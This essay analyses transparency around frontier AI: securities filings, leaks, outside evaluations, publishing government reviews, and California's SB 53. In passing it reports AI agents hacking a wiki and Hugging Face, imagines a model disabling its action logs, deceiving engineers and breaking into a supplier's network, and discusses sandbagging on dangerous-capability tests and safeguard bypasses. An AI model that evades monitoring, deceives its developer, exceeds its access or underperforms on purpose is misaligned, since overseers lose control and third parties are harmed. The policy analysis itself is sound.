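Anthropic's S-1 gave the public a clearer picture of how much the company uses its own models. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures are more precise than the "large majority" in the company's August risk report, but the increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research speed.

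In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that it might soon meet its safety threshold for AI-accelerated research and then, on November 10, that it had met it. Outsiders can't tell whether the change was prompted by METR's review five days earlier, the risk of lawsuits or new internal evidence.

Securities law exists to protect investors, whose interests can differ a lot from the public's. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected cost to the world is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. An investor might reasonably care more about an expensive contract for computing power than about the risk of the accident.

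Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A delay to one model could matter to someone buying shares in Anthropic but hardly matter to a shareholder in Google's parent, Alphabet, which has a huge advertising business. A company that stays private doesn't file an S-1.

Once a company's shares are trading, it must report every quarter and disclose any material cybersecurity incident, generally within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. This could make some incidents public much sooner. The public did not learn that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki until more than three months after it happened. But the company first decides what is material, and an agent's escape from a test might not qualify if it costs the company little.

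### Leaks, court records and employees

The public has learned more about the White House framework from leaks than from the lawsuit. On August 4, several people briefed on that day's White House meetings with companies told Axios that, under the framework, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). They also said that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art".

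Readers couldn't check the wording, though, or find out why the sources were talking. The policy may also have been changing, so even an accurate leak could soon be out of date. A day later, The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, and officials gave the document's "evolving nature" as one reason for keeping it secret.

Lawsuits can produce better evidence, because each side must usually give the other relevant documents in a process called discovery. Many of these documents stay confidential, but some become public when a lawyer files them or a judge describes them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. Judge William Alsup wrote in a June 2025 order that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million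 from another pirate library in 2022. It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

Discovery in this case revealed far more than an Anthropic system card's mention of a "proprietary mix" of data, but the information came out three to four years after the downloads. Discovery covers only what is relevant to the dispute, so a copyright case may reveal a lot about books and nothing about how well a model can hack. If the two sides settle, as they did in this case, new documents usually stop coming out.

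Employees can reveal things that outsiders don't know to ask about. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022. He said the two companies' joint safety board had not approved the test beforehand. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some users had received results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test in advance.

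Microsoft's confirmation makes this a particularly good example, since most employees' claims about internal events remain unconfirmed. Employees who speak out can also lose money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company was threatening departing employees with the loss of their equity if they didn't sign a promise never to criticize it. He refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported on it in May 2024. Some state laws now protect employees who report certain dangers, but those who talk to the press may still risk their careers.

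### What outside testers can measure

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the same set of benchmarks on many models and combines the scores into an index. It also measures speed and price. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, runs its own tests and collects other people's results to track progress over time. Developers' system cards are hard to compare because they use different tests and settings. Both organizations help with this because a single tester can use the same method for every model.

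These scores have sampling error. If a model gets 60% on a test with 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 53% to 67%. A rival that scores 64% on the same test may not be any better. More questions would reduce this error, but they wouldn't correct an inflated score if the developer had trained the model on the answers.

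An outside test is also better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. If a tester gets a model to write a working attack on a browser, the model clearly has that ability, but if the attack fails, a more skilled tester with better tools might still succeed. Safeguards make this worse, because a refusal may hide an ability. With Fable 5, the answers might even come from an older model.

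Even a skilled outsider cannot test an unreleased model, inspect how a company protects its model's weights or count the incidents inside the company.

### Estimating training computation

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation, though they can't measure it. The simplest method uses the number of parameters (the model's weights), N, and the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model was trained on, D. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation, C, is roughly 6 × N × D.

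Meta disclosed both figures for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure.

Most developers of closed frontier models publish neither number, so analysts may start from the hardware instead. Suppose news reports and satellite images suggest that a company trained a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the run lasted 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and used 40% of the chips' capacity, the total would be 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. But if the run could have lasted anywhere from 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 50% of capacity, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26. Uncertainty about the number of chips would widen that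 range further.

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's computation by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose computation is known. This assumes that the developer was about as efficient as others, which may be wrong for a company with better algorithms. Epoch AI is 90% confident that its best estimates are within a factor of three of the truth, the next group within a factor of ten, and the most speculative within a factor of about thirty.

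Such estimates are accurate enough to show that training compute has grown enormously over the years, but often not to establish whether a particular model crosses a legal threshold. Biden's order, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a model is estimated at 10^26 and the estimate could be off by a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27.

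### What limits outside evaluators

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, based on a study of seven leading developers, found that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Companies have a real reason to suspend suspicious accounts, because testing whether a model will help with a crime can look much like trying to commit one, but this also lets them decide who may look for flaws in their products.

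Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one developer even though the same flaw may affect several companies' models. They propose legal protection for good-faith research, a standard report form, and a center that would pass each report to every affected company.

Evaluators whom a company invites to test its models can learn more than other outsiders, but the company sets the conditions. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, these evaluators often have little time, little information and limited access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they usually work under contracts that neither regulators nor the public can see, and that companies often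 update a system without giving outsiders a chance to test it again. The original results may therefore describe a different version from the one a reader is using.

System cards also contain fewer independent tests than their length might suggest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the people who ran them. Developers ran about 353 of them (68%) themselves. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly in the rest, and developers funded some of the groups that helped evaluate their models.

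Whether the public learns about a bad result depends partly on who controls publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside companies, warns that a developer with that control can disclose only that a review took place. METR didn't need the approval of the four companies in its spring report to publish it, but the report lacked some supporting context, and METR didn't mark every redaction.

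### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

On November 18, 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues of how companies and policymakers had responded to outside evaluations. Casper and his colleagues identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026.

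Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged 179 of them to be significant risks. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company described a step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

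The 86% may include dangers that companies fixed quietly, because the study counts an undisclosed fix as no response. A company's lawyers might prefer that to publicly admitting that the product had been dangerous. The study also leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and companies fixed before release. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how careful companies are, but much better evidence about what the public can confirm. For about six in seven of the significant risks, a customer who read the evaluator's report would have found no public account from the company of a proportionate fix.

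## Arguments for and against publishing government reviews

The US government tests versions of models that outsiders will never see, so it could tell the public much more than it does. But people who debate whether it should are often talking about different documents. One is the rulebook, which sets out which models the government reviews, who reviews them and what happens if officials object. Another is the report on a particular model. A third is the explanation for a restriction, such as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. A good reason for withholding one of these may not apply to the others. For example, a report on a model might describe a working attack, which the rulebook would not need to include.

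The critics have asked for different documents too. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked White House officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", after press reports that they had told CAISI to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led 28 groups in asking President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models, which would give the public the rules but not the results Budd wanted. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department on June 18 for its reasons for restricting Anthropic's models (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). If the White House published its seven-page framework, it would meet most of the 28 groups' request but none of Budd's or the House members'.

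The administration has said little in public to defend its secrecy. Semafor asked the White House in August why it was keeping the framework private and got no answer, although officials had told companies they were planning a public event to promote it. The best arguments for secrecy therefore come mostly from others, including some who oppose secrecy.

### The rules of review

The 28 groups include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accept that the government may have to withhold some passages, but say it has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warn that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees.

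Some evidence supports this concern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so companies that expected to be reviewed helped shape rules that their smaller competitors couldn't read. A company that doesn't know what reviewers look for has to guess how to prepare.

The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, though. Forlini found that a variety of smaller companies also attended the August meeting. Axios reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that briefing the developers of open-source models would resolve most of the complaint about competition. That wouldn't help voters or members of Congress who are trying to write their own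 rules. We could test the competition argument by checking whether companies that missed the briefing submit fewer models or wait longer for an answer. People in the industry told Semafor they feared that such companies wouldn't take part at all, in which case secrecy would undermine a program that depends on voluntary participation.

The usual argument for keeping the rules secret is that publishing them would show adversaries what the government checks and what it misses. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but grants that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, also accepts secrecy for anything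 that could help someone carry out an attack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a "covered model" or the criteria for judging one.

He seems right about the definitions. The concern about adversaries applies to the tests, which the executive order already classifies. An attacker gains very little from knowing who conducts a review, how long it takes or how a hospital becomes a "trusted partner".

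Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide, because a developer that knew the exact score at which a model becomes covered might adjust a model to score just below it. But the order lets developers ask whether a model would be covered, so a company that asks about several models will learn roughly where the threshold is. Secrecy therefore mostly keeps the threshold from the public and from developers with few models. Officials could describe the threshold in words, such as "can attack a well-defended network without human help", and keep the number secret.

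The White House has also cited the framework's "evolving nature". An evolving document should carry a date and version number, as companies' safety frameworks do, but the fact that it changes is a weak reason to withhold it.

### Results for each model

The case for withholding some results is stronger, because a full test report contains information that attackers and competitors could use. Mistakes in that information are also the most likely to matter.

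Under the order, the director of the NSA helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it. Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. Even careful testers make errors, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows with an example from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did worse than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments had unnoticed problems.

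METR learned of this in private and then made it public. Someone who favors secrecy could reasonably conclude that the government needs a good confidential reviewer but not public reports. To test this, officials could give one group of experts the full report on an old model and another group only a public version, then compare the errors each group found.

Budd argues that published findings help other researchers and businesses. He cites CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which he says lets companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The strongest objection is that buyers can already read independent tests of any model on sale, and most buyers will never use the version without safeguards that the government tests. But the government can show how much of a closed model's good behavior depends on its filters, which independent testers can't do, and it can use the same tests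 for every company. It is unclear whether buyers would use this information. Interviewing businesses that read the DeepSeek reports would be an inexpensive way to start finding out.

Londoño worries about favoritism. When officials review a model in secret, people can suspect cronyism if they clear it and a political grudge if they block it. Publishing results would make unequal treatment easier to see, because officials who restricted only one of two models with the same score would have to explain why. A determined official could still choose tests that suit a friendly company.

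He also asks whether a company could still be held liable if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway. Government approval may reassure customers who don't know what officials checked. Publishing the review won't necessarily fix this and could make it worse. For example, a report on hacking might reassure a hospital whose concern is bad medical advice. The report would need to state clearly what the testers left out. An experiment could measure the effect of publication by telling some buyers only that the government had reviewed a model, showing others the full report, and asking both groups what they would trust the model to do.

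The most serious objection to publishing is that results could help attackers. Gizmodo mentioned this concern, among others, in its account of the halt in CAISI's reports. A detailed report could show which techniques bring out a model's most dangerous abilities and which safeguards fail. Charnock and colleagues warn that full test transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on testing for dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

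These are good reasons to withhold transcripts and techniques, but weaker reasons to withhold scores. The government already publishes the scores most useful to an attacker, which are those for open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, whose safeguards anyone can remove. A score for a closed American model with its safeguards off describes a system that an attacker would have to steal. If officials think scores are dangerous, they are withholding the less dangerous ones. Security analysts could check whether criminals switched to GLM-5.3 before or after CAISI's report.

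Publishing the test questions is also a bad idea because it can make later scores misleading. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can really answer half of them. If 40 of the questions get into its training data and it memorizes the answers, it will score 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 instead of 50. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may instead want a low score. To stay below a threshold, it could train its model to fail or refuse those particular tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Publishing a score causes neither problem. Testers can detect either one by keeping a second set of similar questions secret and checking whether the model's scores on the two sets differ.

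Companies might also share less if they expected the government to publish its reviews. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The order promises them confidentiality, and companies have set similar conditions. One safety framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, makes sharing with the government subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". A developer that feared embarrassing headlines could submit its model later, leave out the version without safeguards, or submit nothing.

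METR's experience suggests that publishing reviews need not deter companies from taking part. Anthropic joined METR's spring assessment of four companies, which ended in a public report, and gave METR access for another assessment in the fall. But the companies could remove sensitive material, and METR can't order anyone to withdraw a model. The government can, so companies have more to fear from a bad finding but also take a greater risk if they refuse to participate. Officials could test whether publication deters companies by publishing one round of results and seeing what the same companies submit next time. If the companies stopped supplying versions without safeguards, officials could go back to keeping results private and would have lost one round of testing.

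Publishing a review can expose trade secrets, but the risk depends on the kind of report. Anthropic made five redactions in its sabotage risk report, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR read the missing passages and agreed that disclosing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Trade secrets were a bigger problem in METR's later assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, because much of the best evidence was commercially valuable. A government report on how well a model can hack should be more like the sabotage report, since a competitor can't rebuild a model from its hacking scores. CAISI has already published such scores for several American models, as comparisons for a Chinese one.

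Finally, early results can mislead. If officials test a model a month before release, its developer may change it in the meantime. Axios reported that companies at the August meeting heard they should submit models as close to release as possible, which would reduce the problem but leave less time to fix anything the testers found. Evaluators can also correct a report. When Anthropic prepared changes to its February risk report, METR published its original review, an updated one and an explanation of the differences. The government could also test the final version of a few models to see how often its conclusions changed. If they rarely did, this objection would be much weaker.

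### Reasons for a restriction

When officials restrict a model, the people affected want to know what it did, which law the officials used and whether competitors' models can do the same. In June, even members of Congress had trouble finding out. The four House members wrote that their understanding of the Commerce Department's action came from "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts. As they understood it, the department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license and can be sent without issuing a public rule.

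They asked twelve questions, several of them about evidence. They asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, what facts supported the finding of a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and whether models still on the market had the same ability. If the department had evaluated every model against the same standard, they wanted the results. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

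Publishing some of these answers in June could have been dangerous. It may be impossible to explain why a safeguard failed without showing others how to defeat it, and a technique that works on one company's model may work on another's. Outsiders also can't rule out that officials had intelligence about who planned to use such a technique.

But the first of these reasons should weaken with time. Officials could have explained much more once Anthropic had put Fable 5 back on sale with a classifier against the reported technique, provided other developers had also had time to protect their models. Naming the law, the criteria for lifting a restriction or the official in charge would never have helped an attacker. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, gave Congress one such detail when he said the restriction had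 not gone through an interagency review and didn't need to.

Five Democratic senators were still asking about the standards and legal authority in August. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes an "undisclosed national security concern" that turned out to be a narrow way around the safeguards, followed by eighteen days of private negotiations. The senators accept that the government may have had a real security reason, but they worry that businesses will choose Chinese models if American ones can disappear without a predictable reason. Sales and usage figures from before and after June could show whether businesses switched, although it would be hard to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of losing the service.

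A confidential briefing could answer the House members' questions about evidence, and the members offered to hold a classified session if necessary. But developers who want to avoid the next restriction would need officials to publish at least the criteria.

### One invented report and five ways to publish part of it

Most of the people quoted above would accept a compromise between full publication and none. What outsiders could learn differs a lot from one compromise to another, as the hypothetical example below shows.

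Suppose a company gives officials a model called Heron a month before release. The testers turn off its safeguards and give it 80 secret hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. Heron completes 44, or 55%, above the 50% threshold for a "high" risk rating. The full report also describes a way around Heron's safeguards, an unfixed flaw that Heron found in popular office software, and a valuable new training method.

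The testers made two mistakes. They allowed only one attempt at each task, while a real attacker would make more, so the test understates what Heron can do. But their grading program accepts any answer on ten of the tasks, which gave Heron ten successes it may not have earned. Without those tasks, Heron completed 34 of 70, or about 49%, and would have fallen just below the threshold.

A government could publish its methods but not its tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for doing roughly this with chemical and biological tests, and suggests that it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. A report would give the number and type of tasks, the scoring method, the version of the model, the safeguards in use, the results with their uncertainty, and one example task. Readers of the Heron report would notice the single attempt. They could also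 work out that, with only 80 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 66%, so the test can't really show which side of the threshold Heron is on. But they wouldn't find the broken grading unless the example was one of the ten bad tasks.

Officials could make this design more trustworthy with a cryptographic commitment, one of the tools mentioned in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Before the test, they would publish a short code computed from the file of tasks. If they released the file years later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had changed the tasks after seeing the results. This check would not show whether the tasks were good.

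Officials could publish everything after a delay. Software companies already rely on delay. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes how the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have used Mythos to find flaws so that they can be fixed before anyone reports them publicly. In Heron's case, a delay would protect users of the office software, and outsiders would eventually find both of the testers' mistakes. But a delayed report may describe a model that has already been succeeded by another. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so a report published 90 days after Fable 5's release would have come out after its successor. Officials could instead publish the score on release day and the software flaw once there was a fix. They might never publish the tasks, because that would make them harder to reuse.

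A government could publish only a risk level. A busy buyer is more likely to read this than any other version, and it gives attackers nothing they could use. But readers would see that Heron was rated "high" without knowing that it had barely crossed the threshold, or that the grading mistake had pushed it over. If the rules were also secret, readers wouldn't know what "high" meant.

One option is to publish a redacted report and have someone independent check the redactions. METR checked the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. It looked at the nature of each redaction, whether the stated reason was sound, whether Anthropic had weighed the public's interest fairly, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the company. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage. California also has rules for redactions in documents that developers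 must publish.

A checker would probably let officials remove the tasks, the method for bypassing Heron's safeguards, the training method and, until it was fixed, the software flaw. It would object if they removed the fact that Heron had only one attempt at each task. It would find the broken grading only if its job included examining the tests as well as the redactions. It could still miss anything officials had left out of the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included the information it shared only in private correspondence.

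The government would also have to choose a checker. Liu suggests that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centers already have secure facilities, and they depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers. They would therefore be better at resisting pressure from Heron's developer than from the officials who tested it. Giving another organization access to sensitive information also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes that nobody got sensitive information.

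The government could show the full report to cleared researchers or to Congress, who could find both mistakes if they had enough time and expertise. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could supply some of that expertise, but Hickok notes that the executive order gives it no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The public would gain the least from this design, because a member of Congress who thought the rating was wrong might not be allowed to explain why. Letting cleared readers publish a sentence saying whether the evidence supports the rating would partly solve this problem.

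| What officials do | Who can spot the single attempt | Who can spot the broken grading | What a buyer has on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish methods and score, but not tasks | Everyone | Probably nobody outside | The score, its uncertainty and how the testers got it |
| Publish everything after 90 days | Everyone, late | Everyone, late | Nothing |
| Publish only a risk level | Nobody outside | Nobody outside | The word "high" |
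| Publish a checked, redacted report | Everyone | The checker, if it examines the tests | Most of the findings and an opinion on what is missing |
| Show cleared readers everything | Cleared readers | Cleared readers | Nothing, or one sentence |

Officials could combine several of these options. For Heron, they could have had a checker examine the tasks before release, published the methods and score on release day, and described the software flaw after its maker had fixed it. The checker would have found the broken grading before anyone relied on the rating. The main drawback is that the testers would have had to finish early enough in the 30-day window for the checker to review their work.

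## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and proposals for a federal law

Federal officials can choose whether to publish what they learn about a model, and so far they have mostly kept it private. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish certain safety documents and to send others to the state in confidence. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect a year later.

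All three laws followed the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed in 2024. State bills then focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 became narrower still before it passed. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that it was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

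### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so the law would apply to a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

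A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

If a company says that its model falls just below the law's computation limit, outsiders' estimates of the computation used will usually be too rough to disprove the claim. The Carnegie Endowment warned that a limit on computation can also miss smaller models that become dangerous through more efficient training. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, taking into account whether people outside a company could check if they apply to it.

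SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about its training data, the computation it used, or how often its model gives bad medical advice.

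### What goes to the public and what goes to the state

| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A large developer's safety framework | Always on its website, with a review at least once a year |
| The public | Any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| The public | A report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | By the time the developer deploys it |
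| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery |
| A suitable authority, such as the police | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |
| Office of Emergency Services | Large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
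| Legislature and governor | Anonymized, aggregated reports on incidents and on employees' warnings | Every year from January 1, 2027 |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers, protection of unreleased weights and handling of internal use. The company must also follow its framework, so breaking a published promise can now lead to a fine. But the company writes its own promises, and if it says only that it "may" delay a release, it has promised nothing a court could enforce. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change, which makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly.

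When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, its report has to give only seven items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Most customers could find these on a product page. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in its system card. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the number of test questions, the settings or anything else that would let a reader repeat a test.

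The word "deploy" determines when this report is due. It means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Giving a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, therefore seems to count. Use by the company's own staff doesn't count, even if it lasts for months, and neither does giving the model to METR or CAISI for testing. The company must explain in its public framework how it manages the risks of internal use, but it sends its assessments of those risks only to the state.

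Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the material itself, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the redactions.

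The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would face no fine under it.

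Outsiders can't use California's public-records law to get incident reports, assessments of internal use or employees' warnings, because SB 53 exempts them. The legislature's stated reason is that releasing these records could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good argument for confidentiality in the first few weeks after an incident, but the exemption has no end date.

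### One imagined incident

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that an unreleased model has been switching off the software that records its actions and hiding this from engineers. While unmonitored, the model broke into a supplier's network and copied files. The supplier loses $3 million, and nobody gets hurt.

The break-in alone wouldn't have to be reported. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one from stolen weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and $3 million is far too small to suggest such a risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The hidden recordings might qualify, but the company makes that judgment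 first.

If the developer decides that the events qualify as a reportable incident, it must report them to California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The office may share the report with the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but it will not release it to members of the public who request it.

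The company releases the model in, say, June. Its public report has to summarize its risk assessments, which might mention the deception. The company could redact the details on security grounds, but a careful reader would at least see a note that something was missing.

The state's next annual report would go to the legislature and the governor around January 2028, ten months after the discovery. Such reports normally become public. But the law requires the office to combine and anonymize the information, so a citizen might learn that one developer had reported a deceptive model without learning which developer, which model or who the supplier was. If only one or two companies reported anything that year, the office might have to be even vaguer to keep them anonymous.

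If the company instead decides that the incident doesn't qualify, the citizen may never hear about it. The supplier could still speak publicly or report the incident to the office, which has to accept reports from the public. But the supplier may not know that an AI model was responsible.

### Employees who report dangers

An employee could also alert the state. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

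An employee who sues has a fairly strong position. If the employee shows, for example, that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

The weakness of California's AI whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who builds training software and notices something alarming may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations, but a serious danger doesn't always involve a violation.

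SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to the press, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. It protects employees who report to officials, but officials must withhold those reports from public-records requests.

### The first year of SB 53

Several companies released fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, and in December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53. The leading developers' system cards now also serve as the reports the law requires. These companies had published similar documents before, so it is hard to say how much of this the law caused. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

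On February 5, 2026, in the law's second month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, for any model with that rating, and said OpenAI had released this one without them.

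OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it believed this model lacked the latter. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report on the model, so disclosure worked basically as the law intended. But a company that writes an ambiguous rule for itself can use the ambiguity to defend itself when accused of breaking the rule.

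The summer's incidents at OpenAI were more serious. In August the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. SB 53 would not cover the imagined break-in above either if the model hadn't also deceived its developer.

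Attorney General Bonta went ahead with his investigation anyway and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 15 he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The alleged deception concerns OpenAI's claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

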